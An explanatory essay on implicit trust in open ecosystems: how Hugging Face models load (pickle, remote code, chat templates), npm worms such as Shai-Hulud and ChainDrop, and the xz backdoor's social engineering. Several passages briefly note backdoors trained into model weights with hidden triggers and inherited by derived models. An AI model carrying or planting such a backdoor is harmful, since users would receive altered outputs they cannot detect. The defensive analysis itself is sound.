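# Implicit trust among model authors, users and hosting platforms in open model ecosystems

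## What is in a model download, and who is relied on

An open-weight model is a machine-learning model whose weights anyone can download and run. Weights are the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does. Most people get these models from a model hub, a platform where anyone can publish and download them. The largest hub, Hugging Face, had more than 3 million models and more than 18 million users when the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy it in September 2026 (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*).

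Somebody who runs a downloaded model relies on the people who trained it, on anyone who altered or repackaged it, on the hub, and on the programmers of the software that opens the files. Usually this person never decided to rely on them and never checked whether that was wise. This is implicit trust. Ordinary software involves it too, since a finished program depends on a long list of people, code, tools and services, its software supply chain. With models, it can begin with one line of Python that uses Hugging Face's own library, Transformers:

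`model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("google/gemma-7b")`

The user chooses only the task (here, generating text) and the name in quotation marks. The library determines the rest from that name and the files stored under it.

### From a name to a running model

In the name, `google` is the namespace, the account that owns the model, and `gemma-7b` is the repository, the folder on the hub that holds the model's files and their history. The line gives no version, so the library uses the branch "main", according to Hugging Face's *Cache-system reference*. This is normally whatever the owner published last. The library looks up which saved state of the repository "main" currently points to and gets back a commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies that state. The same line of code may therefore load a different model a month later. Pinning, which means requesting one exact version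 by its commit hash, prevents this. Hugging Face's *Loading models* recommends it as an extra precaution for models that include their own code.

The library then downloads the files into a cache on the user's disk. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache*, each file is named by a hash of its content, and several programs share the cache, including vLLM and llama.cpp, two popular runtimes (programs that run models). A hash shows whether two files are identical, but not who made a file or with what intent. Since the hub supplies both the file and the hash, a match proves only that the user received what the hub sent. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who replaces the cached copy. The repository on the hub stays clean, while the user's machine keeps loading the altered files without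 further network traffic.

Next the library reads a configuration file, which gives settings such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary, and uses it to select the program that will do the model's arithmetic. Transformers includes this program for common designs, but for others the repository has to supply its own Python files. These files are called remote code. They are written by the model's author and run on the user's machine, with the user's permissions, when the model loads. The user has to allow this by setting `trust_remote_code=True`. Siddiq and colleagues explain that early neural networks combined standard layers, so a settings file could describe them completely. A model with a new component, such as a new way of encoding the position of words, needs the code that implements it, because otherwise every user would have to rewrite that code. By their count, fewer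 than 2% of the repositories on Hugging Face contained custom code.

Then the library loads the weights into the model, and if the repository offers them in several formats, it prefers the safer one.

A chat model also needs a chat template, a small script that turns a conversation into text for the model to continue. The template comes with the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units a model reads), which the user loads with a second, nearly identical line of code. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, two models that their makers trained from the same base. They mark the speakers very differently, and either would perform far worse with the wrong markers, so users have good reason to accept whatever template comes with the model. Model authors write these templates in Jinja, a templating language that allows Python-like code, as Hugging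 Face's *Template writing* notes, and the user's messages pass through the script before reaching the model.

### What the file formats can make a machine do

Pickle is Python's general format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and these can call functions chosen by the file's author, so opening the file can run a program. Attackers have used this to steal credentials from people who loaded a model. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a restricted mode in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. This mode rebuilds only arrays of numbers and simple values and blocks all other imports. The file alone then no longer restores the model, so the user has to get the model's definition from somewhere else.

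Safetensors, which Hugging Face introduced in 2022, holds only numbers and a short header that describes them, so loading it runs no code. This protection covers only the weights file, though. A repository that offers its weights as safetensors can also require remote code, in which case the author's program still runs.

GGUF is a common format among people who run models on their own computers. Hugging Face's *GGUF* describes it as a single file of metadata and weights for GGML, a framework written in C and C++. It supports quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision so that a model fits on a smaller machine. The metadata usually include the settings, the tokenizer's vocabulary and, for chat models, the template. A GGUF file cannot call Python functions the way a pickle file can, but the runtime still has to interpret the template, which is a script. C and C++ also leave memory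 management largely to the programmer, so a mistake in the code that reads the file can let a malformed file do things the format was not designed to allow.

Digregorio and colleagues argue more generally that a model's file format guarantees less about security than people think. They examined frameworks that restore a complete model and advertise security, often on the grounds that their files contain data instead of code. They found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a model file run arbitrary code. Some defeated the "safe mode" of Keras, a popular library for building neural networks. The flaws were in loaders that reconstruct a whole model from a description, which is a far bigger job than reading arrays of numbers, so they are weaker evidence against safetensors.

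### The parties and what each could do

Suppose someone wants a model that can answer medical questions on a laptop. A lab trained the original, or base, model. Someone else trained it further on medical texts, producing a derived model. A third person quantised that model and published it as a GGUF file. The hub stores all three repositories, and llama.cpp opens the file. The user chose the last repository, probably by its name, and may not know who trained the two earlier models.

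| Party | What it controls | What it could do to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Base-model lab | Training data, original weights, often the model's code | Train in behaviour that derived models inherit; ship harmful remote code |
| Modifier | Further training or merging, and the new repository | Change the model's answers; add harmful code to a copy of a harmless model |
| Repackager | File format, precision, settings, chat template | Substitute other weights; rewrite the template; build a malformed file |
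| Hub operator | Which files a name leads to; scans and badges | Serve altered files; overlook malicious ones; let a name pass to a stranger |
| Library and runtime maintainers | The code that reads the files; the default settings | Run anything with the user's rights; leave a flaw that a file can exploit |

Most of what the table lists could also happen by accident. Siddiq and colleagues point out that model authors who know little about security publish unsafe loading code or leave passwords in it without meaning any harm.

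The repackager's work is unusually hard to check. Quantisation changes almost every number in the file, so its hash cannot match any that the lab published. Someone could quantise the original weights with the same tool and compare the results, but they would then have their own quantised copy and little need for the repackager's.

Hub operators get less attention than uploaders, though they are better placed to tamper with models. *An Empirical Study of Artifacts and Security Risks in the Pre-trained Model* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2022), a survey of eight model hubs, lists a rogue employee with server access among the threats. That employee could change weights directly, and many open hubs had no proper check that the file a user downloads is the one the author uploaded.

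A single row of the table can also represent many people. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023) found that any member of an organisation with write access could change every model the organisation owned. Users who trust a lab therefore rely on each of these members to keep their account secure. The 2022 survey found that a small number of people could edit a disproportionate share of the repositories across the whole hub, so an attacker who took over one such account could reach hundreds of models.

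### Reliance in the other directions

In the threat model of Siddiq and colleagues, users trust the platform's interface and default settings to fetch and run code safely, especially when the platform has a good reputation or the model has many downloads. The platform's operators trust contributors to follow safe publishing practices, while contributors rely on the platform to verify models and isolate anything that might do damage. Each group can therefore assume that another is responsible for the checking.

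Jiang and colleagues reported in 2022 that open hubs review neither the uploader nor the model before publication. Hugging Face was the only open hub among the eight they studied. Staff at gated hubs examine each submission first, and commercial hubs publish only their own models. The paper compares the choice between open and gated hubs to the choice between Android's app store and Apple's. Gating limits the number of models a hub can offer. Hugging Face then had 60,904 models, while the largest gated hub, TensorFlow Hub, had 1,273. Open hubs now receive more uploads than any staff could review.

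Hugging Face automatically scans uploads for malware, but it has no control over the user's computer, where the model runs. Siddiq and colleagues found no platform that comprehensively sandboxed an author's code during loading. Although Hugging Face scans every repository, its loading guide still tells users to take care with custom models. This leaves the decision about whether to trust a model to the user, who is the least equipped to make it. Digregorio and colleagues found that most frameworks and hubs address security partially at best, often by shifting responsibility to the user.

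Siddiq and colleagues call the trust among users, authors and platforms implicit and often misplaced. They credit the 2022 paper by Jiang and colleagues with showing that this trust is more implicit, and less well understood, than in traditional software. That is their summary of the paper, which made a more specific argument about traceability. A developer can compare two versions of ordinary software line by line and see what changed, but two versions of a weights file may differ in billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from those differences what the new version will do.

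They also tested whether a model's documentation could fill the gap. A model card is the page where a publisher describes a model, often including its accuracy. Of 239 models for three tasks, 148 had claims that the researchers could test, and they failed to reproduce the stated performance of many of these. Some models, including ones from major companies such as Meta, missed their stated accuracy by more than 5%. These failures don't prove an attack, and differences in set-up may explain some of them. But they do make a mismatch between a model's behaviour and its description weak evidence of an attack, because harmless models show such mismatches too.

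The contrast with ordinary software is perhaps slightly overstated, since developers can read the source code of the packages they use but few read much of it. Still, a determined user can check a package rather than rely on assumptions, which is mostly impossible with a weights file. Users of weights files often lack even provenance, a record of where the model came from and how its makers produced it. One engineer whom Jiang and colleagues interviewed for the 2023 study complained that most training logs were missing.

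### Trusted and trustworthy

A party is trusted if people rely on it, and trustworthy if it deserves that reliance. It can be one without the other. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed machine-learning practitioners and found that security-focused wording in settings and documentation led them to regard the kind of setting the researchers had just broken as trustworthy. Conversely, a careful student's model with eleven downloads may be trustworthy even though nobody relies on it.

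Much of what a hub displays about a model is evidence that other people trust it. In a 2023 study, Jiang and colleagues interviewed only 12 practitioners, recruited from Hugging Face's most prolific contributors. Most of them used popularity to choose a model, as a sign that the community trusted it. Popularity does indicate trust, but it doesn't show whether anyone has checked the model. If earlier users also went by popularity, a high download count adds nothing to what the first few users knew. The ninth most downloaded model on Hugging Face at the time, a language model named SpanBERT, had 6.9 million downloads a month and no model card.

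A verified badge means that the hub confirmed an organisation's identity, which Hugging Face did by checking that the organisation owned its web domain. It does not mean that anyone audited the files. In 2022, only 199 of 6,243 organisations had a badge. Cryptographically signed changes, which let a user confirm who made an edit, were even rarer, and the researchers found them in 132 of 63,182 repositories. The hub has grown about fiftyfold since, so these figures describe its early years.

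It also matters what someone relies on a party for. Malicious code harms the machine, and can copy files or passwords as soon as it runs, however good the model's answers are. A model can also do harm purely through its output, by giving wrong answers or writing insecure programs. It may do so only when a chosen trigger is present, which makes the behaviour a backdoor. Siddiq and colleagues studied harm to the machine and treat attacks on behaviour as a related threat that exploits the same distribution channels and trust. Weights can be used for both kinds of harm. In EvilModel, an unusual attack described in the 2022 survey, researchers hid pieces of malware among a model's weights. The weights did nothing by themselves, since something had to extract and assemble the pieces at run time.

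Precautions against malicious code in a download do little against bad answers from the model, and vice versa. Using the safetensors format and a computer without a network connection protects the machine but does not remove a backdoor in the weights. Thorough testing of a model's answers does not reveal code that copies the user's keys while the model loads. The two harms overlap when a program acts on the model's output, for instance by running commands the model writes, because a bad answer can then damage the machine.

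### Why trust does not pass along the chain

People who download models often extend trust from a party they know to one they don't. They reason that the file must be all right because Hugging Face is reputable and hosts the account, or because a famous lab made the base model. This is trust transfer, which assumes that if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A trusts C, or at least ought to. Christianson and Harbison (1997) argued against this inference in the context of cryptography in *Why isn't trust transitive?*. They used the term "unintensional transitivity" for situations in which B can add to A's trust assumptions without A's explicit consent, and sometimes without A's awareness. They argued that designers of secure systems need not accept such situations, and that the supposed proofs that trust must work this way typically rest on unpalatable logical assumptions.

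Each party's reasons for trust show why the inference fails. Let A be the user with the laptop, B the person who trained the medical model, and C the lab behind the base model. A trusts B because B's earlier models gave good answers. B trusts C because C's model had high test scores and a suitable licence. A's evidence is only about B's skill at training, and B could be excellent at training medical models without ever opening a Python file in the repository. B's evidence doesn't show what C's Python files do when they run. A would have a reason to trust C only if B had checked C for the property A cares about and A had good grounds to think B could judge it well.

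Exposure to risk, however, does pass down the chain. If C's weights contain a backdoor that survives B's training, A receives it even if A has never heard of C. A therefore takes on risks from C without gaining any reason to accept them.

*Living in an impossible world* (Christianson, 2013) argues that trust, in security analysis, is a substitute for certain knowledge, so the less of it users need, the better. Trust that is passed on involuntarily becomes "corrosive", because people lose control of the risks they run, or even knowledge of them. The paper notes that many accounts of online trust instead build on reputation, treat trust as desirable, and model it as transitive, which makes it easier to pass on. Model hubs largely follow this second approach, with their download counts and famous names. It has some merit, since a user who insisted on judging every party personally would never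 run a model. Reputation can be good evidence about a stranger's files if someone with the right skills has examined them, but a user usually cannot tell from a repository's page whether anyone has.

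## npm: relying on packages and maintainers nobody chose

npm is the main source of ready-made code for JavaScript, the language that runs in web browsers and on many servers. It has two parts: a registry, where anyone with an account can publish a package of code, and a tool that downloads packages from it. The people with the right to publish new versions of a package are its maintainers. GitHub, the code-hosting company, runs the registry. Because npm records which packages use which others, researchers can count the strangers that a user relies on.

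### How one package brings in others

Most packages build on other packages, their dependencies, which the author lists in a file called `package.json`. When a developer installs a package, the npm tool downloads everything on this list, then does the same for each of those packages, so a developer who asks for one package may receive dozens. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) compared two popular web frameworks. Express, from npm, depended on 47 other packages, while the core of Spring, written in Java, depended on ten. Many npm packages contain only a few lines of code, so programs need a lot of them.

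A package author can specify one exact version of a dependency or a range, such as anything newer than a given version. With a range, npm selects the version at installation, so two people who install the same package on different days may run different code. A lock file prevents this by recording the exact version of every package in the dependency tree, just as pinning fixes the version of a model. However, it also keeps out security fixes until the developer regenerates the file.

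Every package in the dependency tree has the same powers as the program that uses it. At the time of the study, npm ran any installation scripts in a package with the user's permissions, before the user had started the program. npm also did not require a published package to match the project's public source code, so someone who stole a maintainer's npm account could publish code that appeared nowhere in the project's repository.

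### Seventy-nine packages and 39 maintainers

Zimmermann and colleagues built a map of npm from the registry's own records, up to April 2018. It contained 676,539 packages, 199,327 maintainers and about 4.5 million direct dependencies. They defined the reach of a package as the set of all packages that depend on it, either directly or through others. Reading the map in the opposite direction gives the packages that a given package *p* implicitly trusts, ITP(*p*), which are all those it depends on at any distance. If M(*q*) stands for the maintainers of package *q*, then the implicitly trusted maintainers of *p* are

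$$\mathrm{ITM}(p) = \bigcup_{q \in \mathrm{ITP}(p)} M(q)$$

The implicitly trusted maintainers of a package *p* are everyone who can publish a new version of at least one package that *p* relies on. Suppose A depends on B and C, which both depend on D. Then B, C and D are A's implicitly trusted packages. If one person maintains both C and D, and two others maintain B, A has three implicitly trusted maintainers, because the person who maintains C and D is counted only once.

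On average, an npm package implicitly trusted 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. Its author had chosen only 2.8 of those packages as direct dependencies. The number of direct dependencies had roughly doubled from 1.3 in 2011, and the total had grown much faster because each added package brings its own dependencies.

The number of maintainers a package relied on varied widely. The 10,000 most popular packages typically relied on about 20 maintainers, but 643 of them relied on more than 100. Influence was also concentrated. In 2015, 59 maintainers could each affect more than 10,000 packages, and by 2018 there were 391. Twenty maintainers together could reach more than half of npm. The researchers chose these twenty by repeatedly adding the maintainer who brought in the most new packages. This method doesn't always find the smallest group, so fewer than twenty might have been enough.

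These figures describe what could happen, not what is likely, because the map shows only who is able to put code on a machine. It is also hard to reconcile the paper's average reach of about 230 for a package with its average of 79 packages that a package relies on. Each case of one package relying on another adds one to both totals, so the two averages must be equal over the same set of packages, as the paper notes. The 230 and the 79 presumably come from different sets.

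### How a small risk adds up

Suppose that each maintainer's account has a 0.5% chance of falling to an attacker in a given year. That number is only for illustration, as nobody has measured the real rate. One account stays safe with probability 0.995. If the accounts are independent, all 39 stay safe with probability 0.995^39, or about 0.82, so the chance that an attacker takes over at least one is

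$$1 - 0.995^{39} \approx 0.18$$

A risk that looks negligible for one person comes to 18% a year for an average package, which relies on 39 maintainers. For a package that relies on 100 maintainers, it is 39%. These figures depend heavily on the assumed rate per account. At a rate of 0.1%, the risk for the average package falls to about 4%.

The independence assumption is wrong in several ways, and not all of them make the estimate too low. Attackers send the same deceptive email to many maintainers at once, so accounts tend to be compromised together. If each account's risk stays at 0.5% a year, this clustering makes it less likely that at least one of the 39 is compromised in a given year. In the extreme case, where either all of them are compromised or none are, the chance is 0.5%. Clustering doesn't change the expected number of compromised accounts, about 0.2 a year, but it concentrates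 the losses in rare, large incidents instead of frequent small ones.

Users' risks are also linked, because the same few maintainers appear in a great many dependency trees. Several years may pass with few compromises before one in which half the registry is exposed at once, so the 18% is not a steady yearly share of packages exposed to a compromised maintainer.

The formula's most serious omission is that one compromised account can lead to another. It treats 0.5% as a fixed risk for each account, but if malware on one maintainer's computer steals the means to infect other maintainers, the first compromise raises the risk for every other account. The outbreak dies out if each compromised account leads on average to fewer than one more, but above one it can keep growing until the attacker runs out of accounts or somebody stops it.

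### Shai-Hulud

In July 2018 an attacker used a maintainer's stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of eslint-scope, a component of a popular tool for checking code. Zimmermann and colleagues counted 347 other packages with a greater reach than eslint-scope, and they expected similar or worse attacks to succeed.

In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud, malware that spreads by itself, infected npm packages. When a developer installed an infected package, an installation script started the malware, which searched the computer for credentials. These included tokens, strings of characters that let a program act for a user without a password. Developers often keep tokens on their machines so that they can publish automatically. According to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, the worm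 then logged in to npm as the developer, added its code to the developer's other packages and published them. Anyone who installed those packages could become the next source of infection.

GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* says that the first report came on September 14, and that GitHub removed more than 500 compromised packages and blocked uploads containing known traces of the malware.

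A second version of the worm appeared on November 24, 2025. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counted 796 infected packages, which had 1,092 infected versions and more than 20 million weekly downloads in total. With one stolen npm token, this version could infect up to 100 of the token owner's packages. It published what it stole in public GitHub repositories, and if it found no GitHub credentials on a machine, it searched those repositories for credentials stolen from earlier victims. Datadog, like most firms that report on such attacks, sells products that defend against them, but its list of packages is public and combines the findings of seven firms.

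The 2019 measurements of reach count only packages that depend on an infected package, but Shai-Hulud also spread to packages that didn't. For example, the maintainer of a date library might install an infected testing tool. The library doesn't depend on the tool, so the tool isn't among the packages that the library's users implicitly trust. The worm can still get into the library's next version by using the maintainer's token, which is on the same computer. Users therefore also rely on everything that each of the 39 maintainers installs, and the figures of 79 and 39 understate their exposure to a worm.

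Removing every infected package doesn't end the danger. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) points out that attackers can keep some of the stolen tokens and start a new campaign weeks or months later.

### What npm changed, and the attack of August 2026

GitHub's first response was to restrict tokens. Its September 2025 plan proposed that they expire after seven days. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025), published that October, set a maximum lifetime of 90 days for tokens that can publish, which previously had no limit. The following month, GitHub's *npm security update* (2025) ended the creation of "classic" tokens, an older type, before existing ones were permanently revoked. Short lifetimes help against thieves who save tokens for later, but do little against a worm that uses a token within minutes of finding it.

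Trusted publishing goes further by removing the stored token. A project registers its automated build process with npm, which then accepts new versions directly from that process. Malware on a developer's computer therefore has no long-lived token to copy.

By late July 2026, GitHub had also added opt-in staged publishing, which holds a new version until a maintainer approves it with a second proof of identity, such as a security key. GitHub made influential accounts read-only for 72 hours after a change of email address, which gives the real owner time to react. Version 12 of the npm tool no longer ran installation scripts unless the user approved them, which blocked the method both versions of Shai-Hulud had used.

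A week later, on August 4, a worm called ChainDrop, descended from Shai-Hulud, spread through npm. Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, an analysis from the security firm StepSecurity, counted 444 packages and 2,212 versions infected in under four hours. Fewer packages were infected than in November 2025, but they had over 450 million weekly downloads, compared with 20 million in the earlier attack. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, puts the total at two billion installs a month.

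Such figures overstate the number of victims because they include downloads of every version of a package, most of them by automated systems that fetch the same files repeatedly. The harmful versions were also available only briefly. The most popular package, a storage library named keyv, was back on a safe version after about an hour and 40 minutes. Its harmful release was numbered 6.0.0, so projects set to accept only compatible updates to version 5 didn't receive it automatically.

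ChainDrop began when an attacker used one maintainer's GitHub account to add malicious files to keyv and related projects, then triggered the projects' own release process. npm accepted the result because it trusted that process. The poisoned versions carried valid provenance, a signed record of which source code the build process had used. In March 2026, the lack of such a record had exposed malicious versions of axios, another popular package. This time the record was accurate, but as Likhith puts it, provenance "cannot prove the commit was authorized" (a commit is a recorded change to the source code).

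Trusted publishing had removed the need for an npm token, as GitHub intended, so the attacker didn't need one for these first packages. But users now relied on the security of the GitHub account instead, and the attacker exploited that. The worm then used stolen credentials to infect another 433 packages. For many of the malicious releases, Microsoft found no corresponding change in the public source code, the same gap between repository and package that Zimmermann and colleagues had described seven years earlier. Microsoft advised developers to update to version 12 of the npm tool. ChainDrop also started through an installation script, so version 12's new default would have prevented it from running automatically, but only for people who had already updated.

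Trusted publishing was also vulnerable because npm identified a trusted project by its repository name, which someone else could claim after the owner gave it up. In October, The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reported that a trusted project's registration now expires after 48 hours if nobody has validated it. That month, Trent (2026) listed three worm campaigns from 2026 in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* and described the pattern as ordinary.

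Zimmermann and colleagues had suggested training and vetting the most influential maintainers. In their simulation, vetting about 140 people halved the average number of unvetted maintainers behind a package, and vetting 600 reduced it to fewer than five. However, the simulation stops counting maintainers once they are vetted, which treats their accounts as safe. The keyv account belonged to a genuine maintainer of many popular packages, who would have been an obvious candidate for the first 140. Vetting would help against dishonest maintainers, but an honest one can still lose control of an account, even with the better account protection that the researchers wanted vetting to include.

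### The family trees of models

Models, like packages, can be built on earlier ones. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer et al., 2025) arranges 1.86 million models on Hugging Face into family trees, each starting from a base model and linking parents to their children. The trees vary greatly in size and shape. Some include long chains of descendants, in which people have repeatedly trained one another's models further.

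A single model usually has far fewer ancestors than an npm package has dependencies. The quantised medical model from the previous section had two. Merged models have more because they combine the weights of several parents. Models therefore look safer by the measure used for npm, but a parent's contribution is much harder to inspect than a package's code.

Records of a model's origins are also much worse than npm's records of dependencies. An npm package has to declare its dependencies because the tool uses the list to download them, and a program with a missing dependency usually fails, so authors quickly notice omissions. A derived model already contains everything it inherited and works equally well whether or not anyone records where it came from. Hugging Face lets uploaders name the parent in the model card's metadata, but those who did not record it at the time, or prefer to hide it,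 can leave the field empty and lose nothing.

In family trees built from such metadata, a derived model therefore looks like an original if its maker doesn't name its parent, and its own descendants appear to belong to a separate family. Stalnaker and colleagues, who studied 760,460 Hugging Face models in 2025, reported examples of poor documentation in this supply chain and called for automatic checks for inconsistencies. Such checks can find contradictions between two records but are little help when nobody made a record.

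Even the information people declare about a model can change as others modify it. Laufer and colleagues found that licences tend to drift from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive or "copyleft" ones (which require derived works to stay open), often in violation of the parent's licence. A company that checks only the last model in a chain may see a licence that allows commercial use, even though the lab that trained the original never gave that permission. The company is relying on the modifier's right to offer those terms, probably without knowing that this right is in question. Model cards also became shorter from parent to child and more often contained template or automatically generated text, so users of later generations tend to get less information about a model with a longer history.

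Models also differ from packages in how updates spread, which has advantages as well as drawbacks. A package and its dependencies remain separate files, so when a maintainer fixes one, everyone who uses it gets the fix at their next update. A derived model does not contain its parent as a separate part. If a lab finds a fault in its base model and publishes corrected weights, the derived models keep the fault until their makers repeat the further training, merging or compression on the new version. Many makers will have moved on to other projects by then.

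For the same reason, an attack like ChainDrop cannot spread through existing weights. Someone who takes over a lab's account today can replace the lab's files, but the medical model that a stranger made from them last year does not change. Only copies made after the takeover inherit the change. The direct threat to someone who downloads the medical model comes from the account that publishes it and from anything already in its ancestors' weights when they were copied. Worms can still spread through the software that loads the model, because it consists of ordinary packages with dependencies.

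The lack of records matters most after someone discovers a problem. During the Shai-Hulud attack, CISA told organisations to search their lock files for affected packages, including those deep in the dependency tree. A developer could find out in minutes whether a project had used an affected package. If researchers found a backdoor in a popular base model, its users would have no equivalent list to search. The researchers could find descendants whose makers had named the parent. Other descendants, including quantised copies, would be hard to trace, and their users might never learn that the warning applied to them.

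## The xz backdoor: relying on a maintainer's record

The person who put a backdoor into xz, a file-compression tool that comes with most versions of Linux, had the project maintainer's permission to publish new versions. The maintainer gave this permission after more than a year of apparently good work, so the attacker didn't need stolen credentials, which the npm worms used to spread.

Lasse Collin and others designed the xz format between 2005 and 2008, and Collin kept maintaining the software as an unpaid hobby. A Linux distribution combines thousands of open-source programs into a complete operating system, and distributions such as Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora came to depend on xz. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages use it.

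### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

On October 29, 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the xz project a small, harmless patch (a proposed code change), according to programmer Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (research!rsc, 2024). More patches followed, and they look fine even in hindsight. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts over 500 patches by Jia Tan across several GitHub projects.

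The complaints began in April 2022, when an account named Jigar Kumar wrote that patches spent years on the project's mailing list, although Collin had already accepted four of Jia Tan's. In May, someone named Dennis Ens asked whether the Java version of xz was still maintained. Collin apologised for being slow and said Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. In June the emails became harsher, and Kumar wrote that "progress will not happen until there is new maintainer". Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited his ability to care for the project, and that he was not paid for it. Ens sympathised and suggested that he hand it over. By June 29, Collin was calling Jia Tan practically a co-maintainer.

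Kumar and Ens were probably invented. The journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of the email addresses involved appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. *Closing the Chain* (2025) lists both as suspected sock puppets, fake accounts that one person runs to look like several. The evidence is circumstantial, but the emails clearly show the effect on Collin.

Jia Tan's rights grew in small steps. By the end of 2022 they could add code to the project directly, and in March 2023 they published their first release. Two days later they redirected to themselves the bug reports from OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service for open-source software. That June, an account named Hans Jansen contributed a speed improvement that was later used to attach the backdoor. In July Jia Tan switched off that feature in OSS-Fuzz's tests, and in January 2024 they moved the project's website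 to a location they controlled. Each of these steps had an ordinary explanation, and Cox allows that the change to the tests may have been innocuous on its own.

### The backdoor and the slow login

On February 23, 2024, Jia Tan added binary files to the project's folder of test data, with most of the backdoor disguised inside them. A compression library needs odd and damaged files for testing. Since long before Jia Tan arrived, the folder's description had said that many of the files were handmade and that no better "source code" for them existed, so reviewers had no readable source to check.

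The script that activated the hidden code was in the release archive, a bundle of source files that a maintainer prepares for each version and that distributions use to build their own packages. These archives normally include a few generated files that the public repository lacks, so an extra file arouses no suspicion. In the archive for version 5.6.0, published on February 24, one such file was a build script that Jia Tan had altered. It extracted the hidden code from the test files and inserted it into xz's library, liblzma, but only when someone was building a Debian or RPM package (RPM is Fedora's format). A programmer who compiled xz at home would therefore normally have got a clean copy.

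The backdoor targeted sshd, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. The OpenSSH project's own version of sshd doesn't use liblzma. But Debian and several other distributions had modified sshd to notify systemd, which starts and supervises programs on Linux, and systemd's library loaded liblzma. Because of this added convenience, administrators on those systems relied on Jia Tan for the security of their logins. The backdoor let the attacker send a hidden command at the start of a connection and have the server run it, without logging in.

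Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test version of Debian were using a lot of processor time. A failed login that used to take 0.299 seconds now took 0.807. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. He traced both problems to liblzma and at first suspected Debian's package, then found the malicious code in the original releases. He published the finding on March 29 in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), a day after privately warning the distributions. In the message, he says he is not a security researcher.

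By then the code had been public for almost five weeks. Debian had put it in its unstable version within two days and in its testing version by March 5, and Fedora had shipped it in the beta of its next release. On March 28, the day of Freund's private warning, Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to adopt it too. The Intercept (2024) wrote that Freund had averted a large-scale catastrophe, while Red Hat, the company behind Fedora, stressed that the attack reached only a very limited set of systems. Both descriptions are accurate, since most of the affected systems ran pre-release versions that had not yet reached ordinary servers. The figure of 30,000 packages is a poor measure of the danger because it counts everything that uses xz, whereas the backdoor worked through sshd on particular distributions.

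The attacker was also short of time. On February 29 a developer proposed that systemd's library stop loading liblzma, a change that would apparently have defeated the attack. The systemd project accepted it on March 5. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont speculated that the attacker knew this was coming and hurried. On March 9 Jia Tan released a second version of the backdoor to stop the Valgrind errors and gave a false explanation for them. Hans Jansen then reappeared to urge Debian to upgrade.

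### What a good record is evidence of

Collin gave access to someone with a long record of useful work, which is how most open-source projects decide. For *Committed to Trust*, Wermke, Wöhler and colleagues (2022) interviewed 27 owners, maintainers and contributors about such decisions. In larger projects, people often know only a newcomer's username, so they judge by earlier contributions and their experience of working with the person, as one of the researchers explains in CASA's *Security in Openness*. Only about half of the interviewees reported any guidelines for contributing, and some said their projects had no specific security guidelines. According to Theobald (2022), in *Security of open source software*, smaller projects seemed to deal with questions of trust only after something had gone wrong, and often lacked the staff and money for elaborate reviews.

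Few of those interviewed had experienced a real incident. They had received suspicious contributions, but these were usually so badly made that they were easy to recognise, like spam. From this kind of experience, maintainers learn to expect harmful code to come from strangers and look poor. Twenty-seven interviews are too few to establish how common any practice is, but larger studies have had similar findings. *How to Gain Commit Rights in Modern Top Open Source Communities?* (2024) found that developers were more likely to get access if they submitted good code, reviewed other people's code and worked on closely related projects. Jia Tan's record would have looked good by these standards.

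Some projects require more than a good record. According to snarky.ca's *Becoming an OSS project maintainer is about trust*, anyone joining the core developers of Python's main implementation needs a nomination from an existing member, who promises to watch the newcomer's first changes. Such supervision wouldn't have exposed Jia Tan, whose first changes were fine. Checking a newcomer's identity in person would have made Jia Tan harder to invent, but an identity document doesn't reveal intentions.

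The projects that most need a new maintainer may also be the least selective in choosing one. *A grounded theory of Community Package Maintenance Organizations* (2021) studied groups that take over packages whose authors have left. These groups usually make people earn the right to change code, but the preliminary findings suggest that they often skip this when recruiting someone to maintain an adopted package.

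A good record is some evidence that a maintainer can be trusted. Suppose 1,000 people offer to help run projects like xz, and 11 of them mean harm. Ten are impatient or clumsy, and one is prepared to do two years of honest work first. If two years of observation expose the ten, the share of attackers among the remaining candidates falls from 1.1% to about 0.1%. Another ten years of observation would not reduce it further, because the patient attacker's patches are as good as everyone else's. The wait makes an attack more expensive, which probably deters most people, but access to a large share of the world's servers could be worth two years' salary.

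Automated judgements of trust have the same weakness. *Anomalicious* (2021), by Gonzalez and colleagues, presents a detector for suspicious code changes that labels each contributor trusted or untrusted, using six factors such as the age of the account, the number of changes and the share of proposals the project rejected. The researchers tested it on 15 repositories known to contain malware. It found the malicious change in eight, and every author in the seven it missed counted as trusted, according to slides by Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu. *ARMS* (2025) proposed systems that measure contributors' reputations, on the grounds that checking files alone is not enough. Any score that mainly rewards a long history of accepted work would have rated Jia Tan highly.

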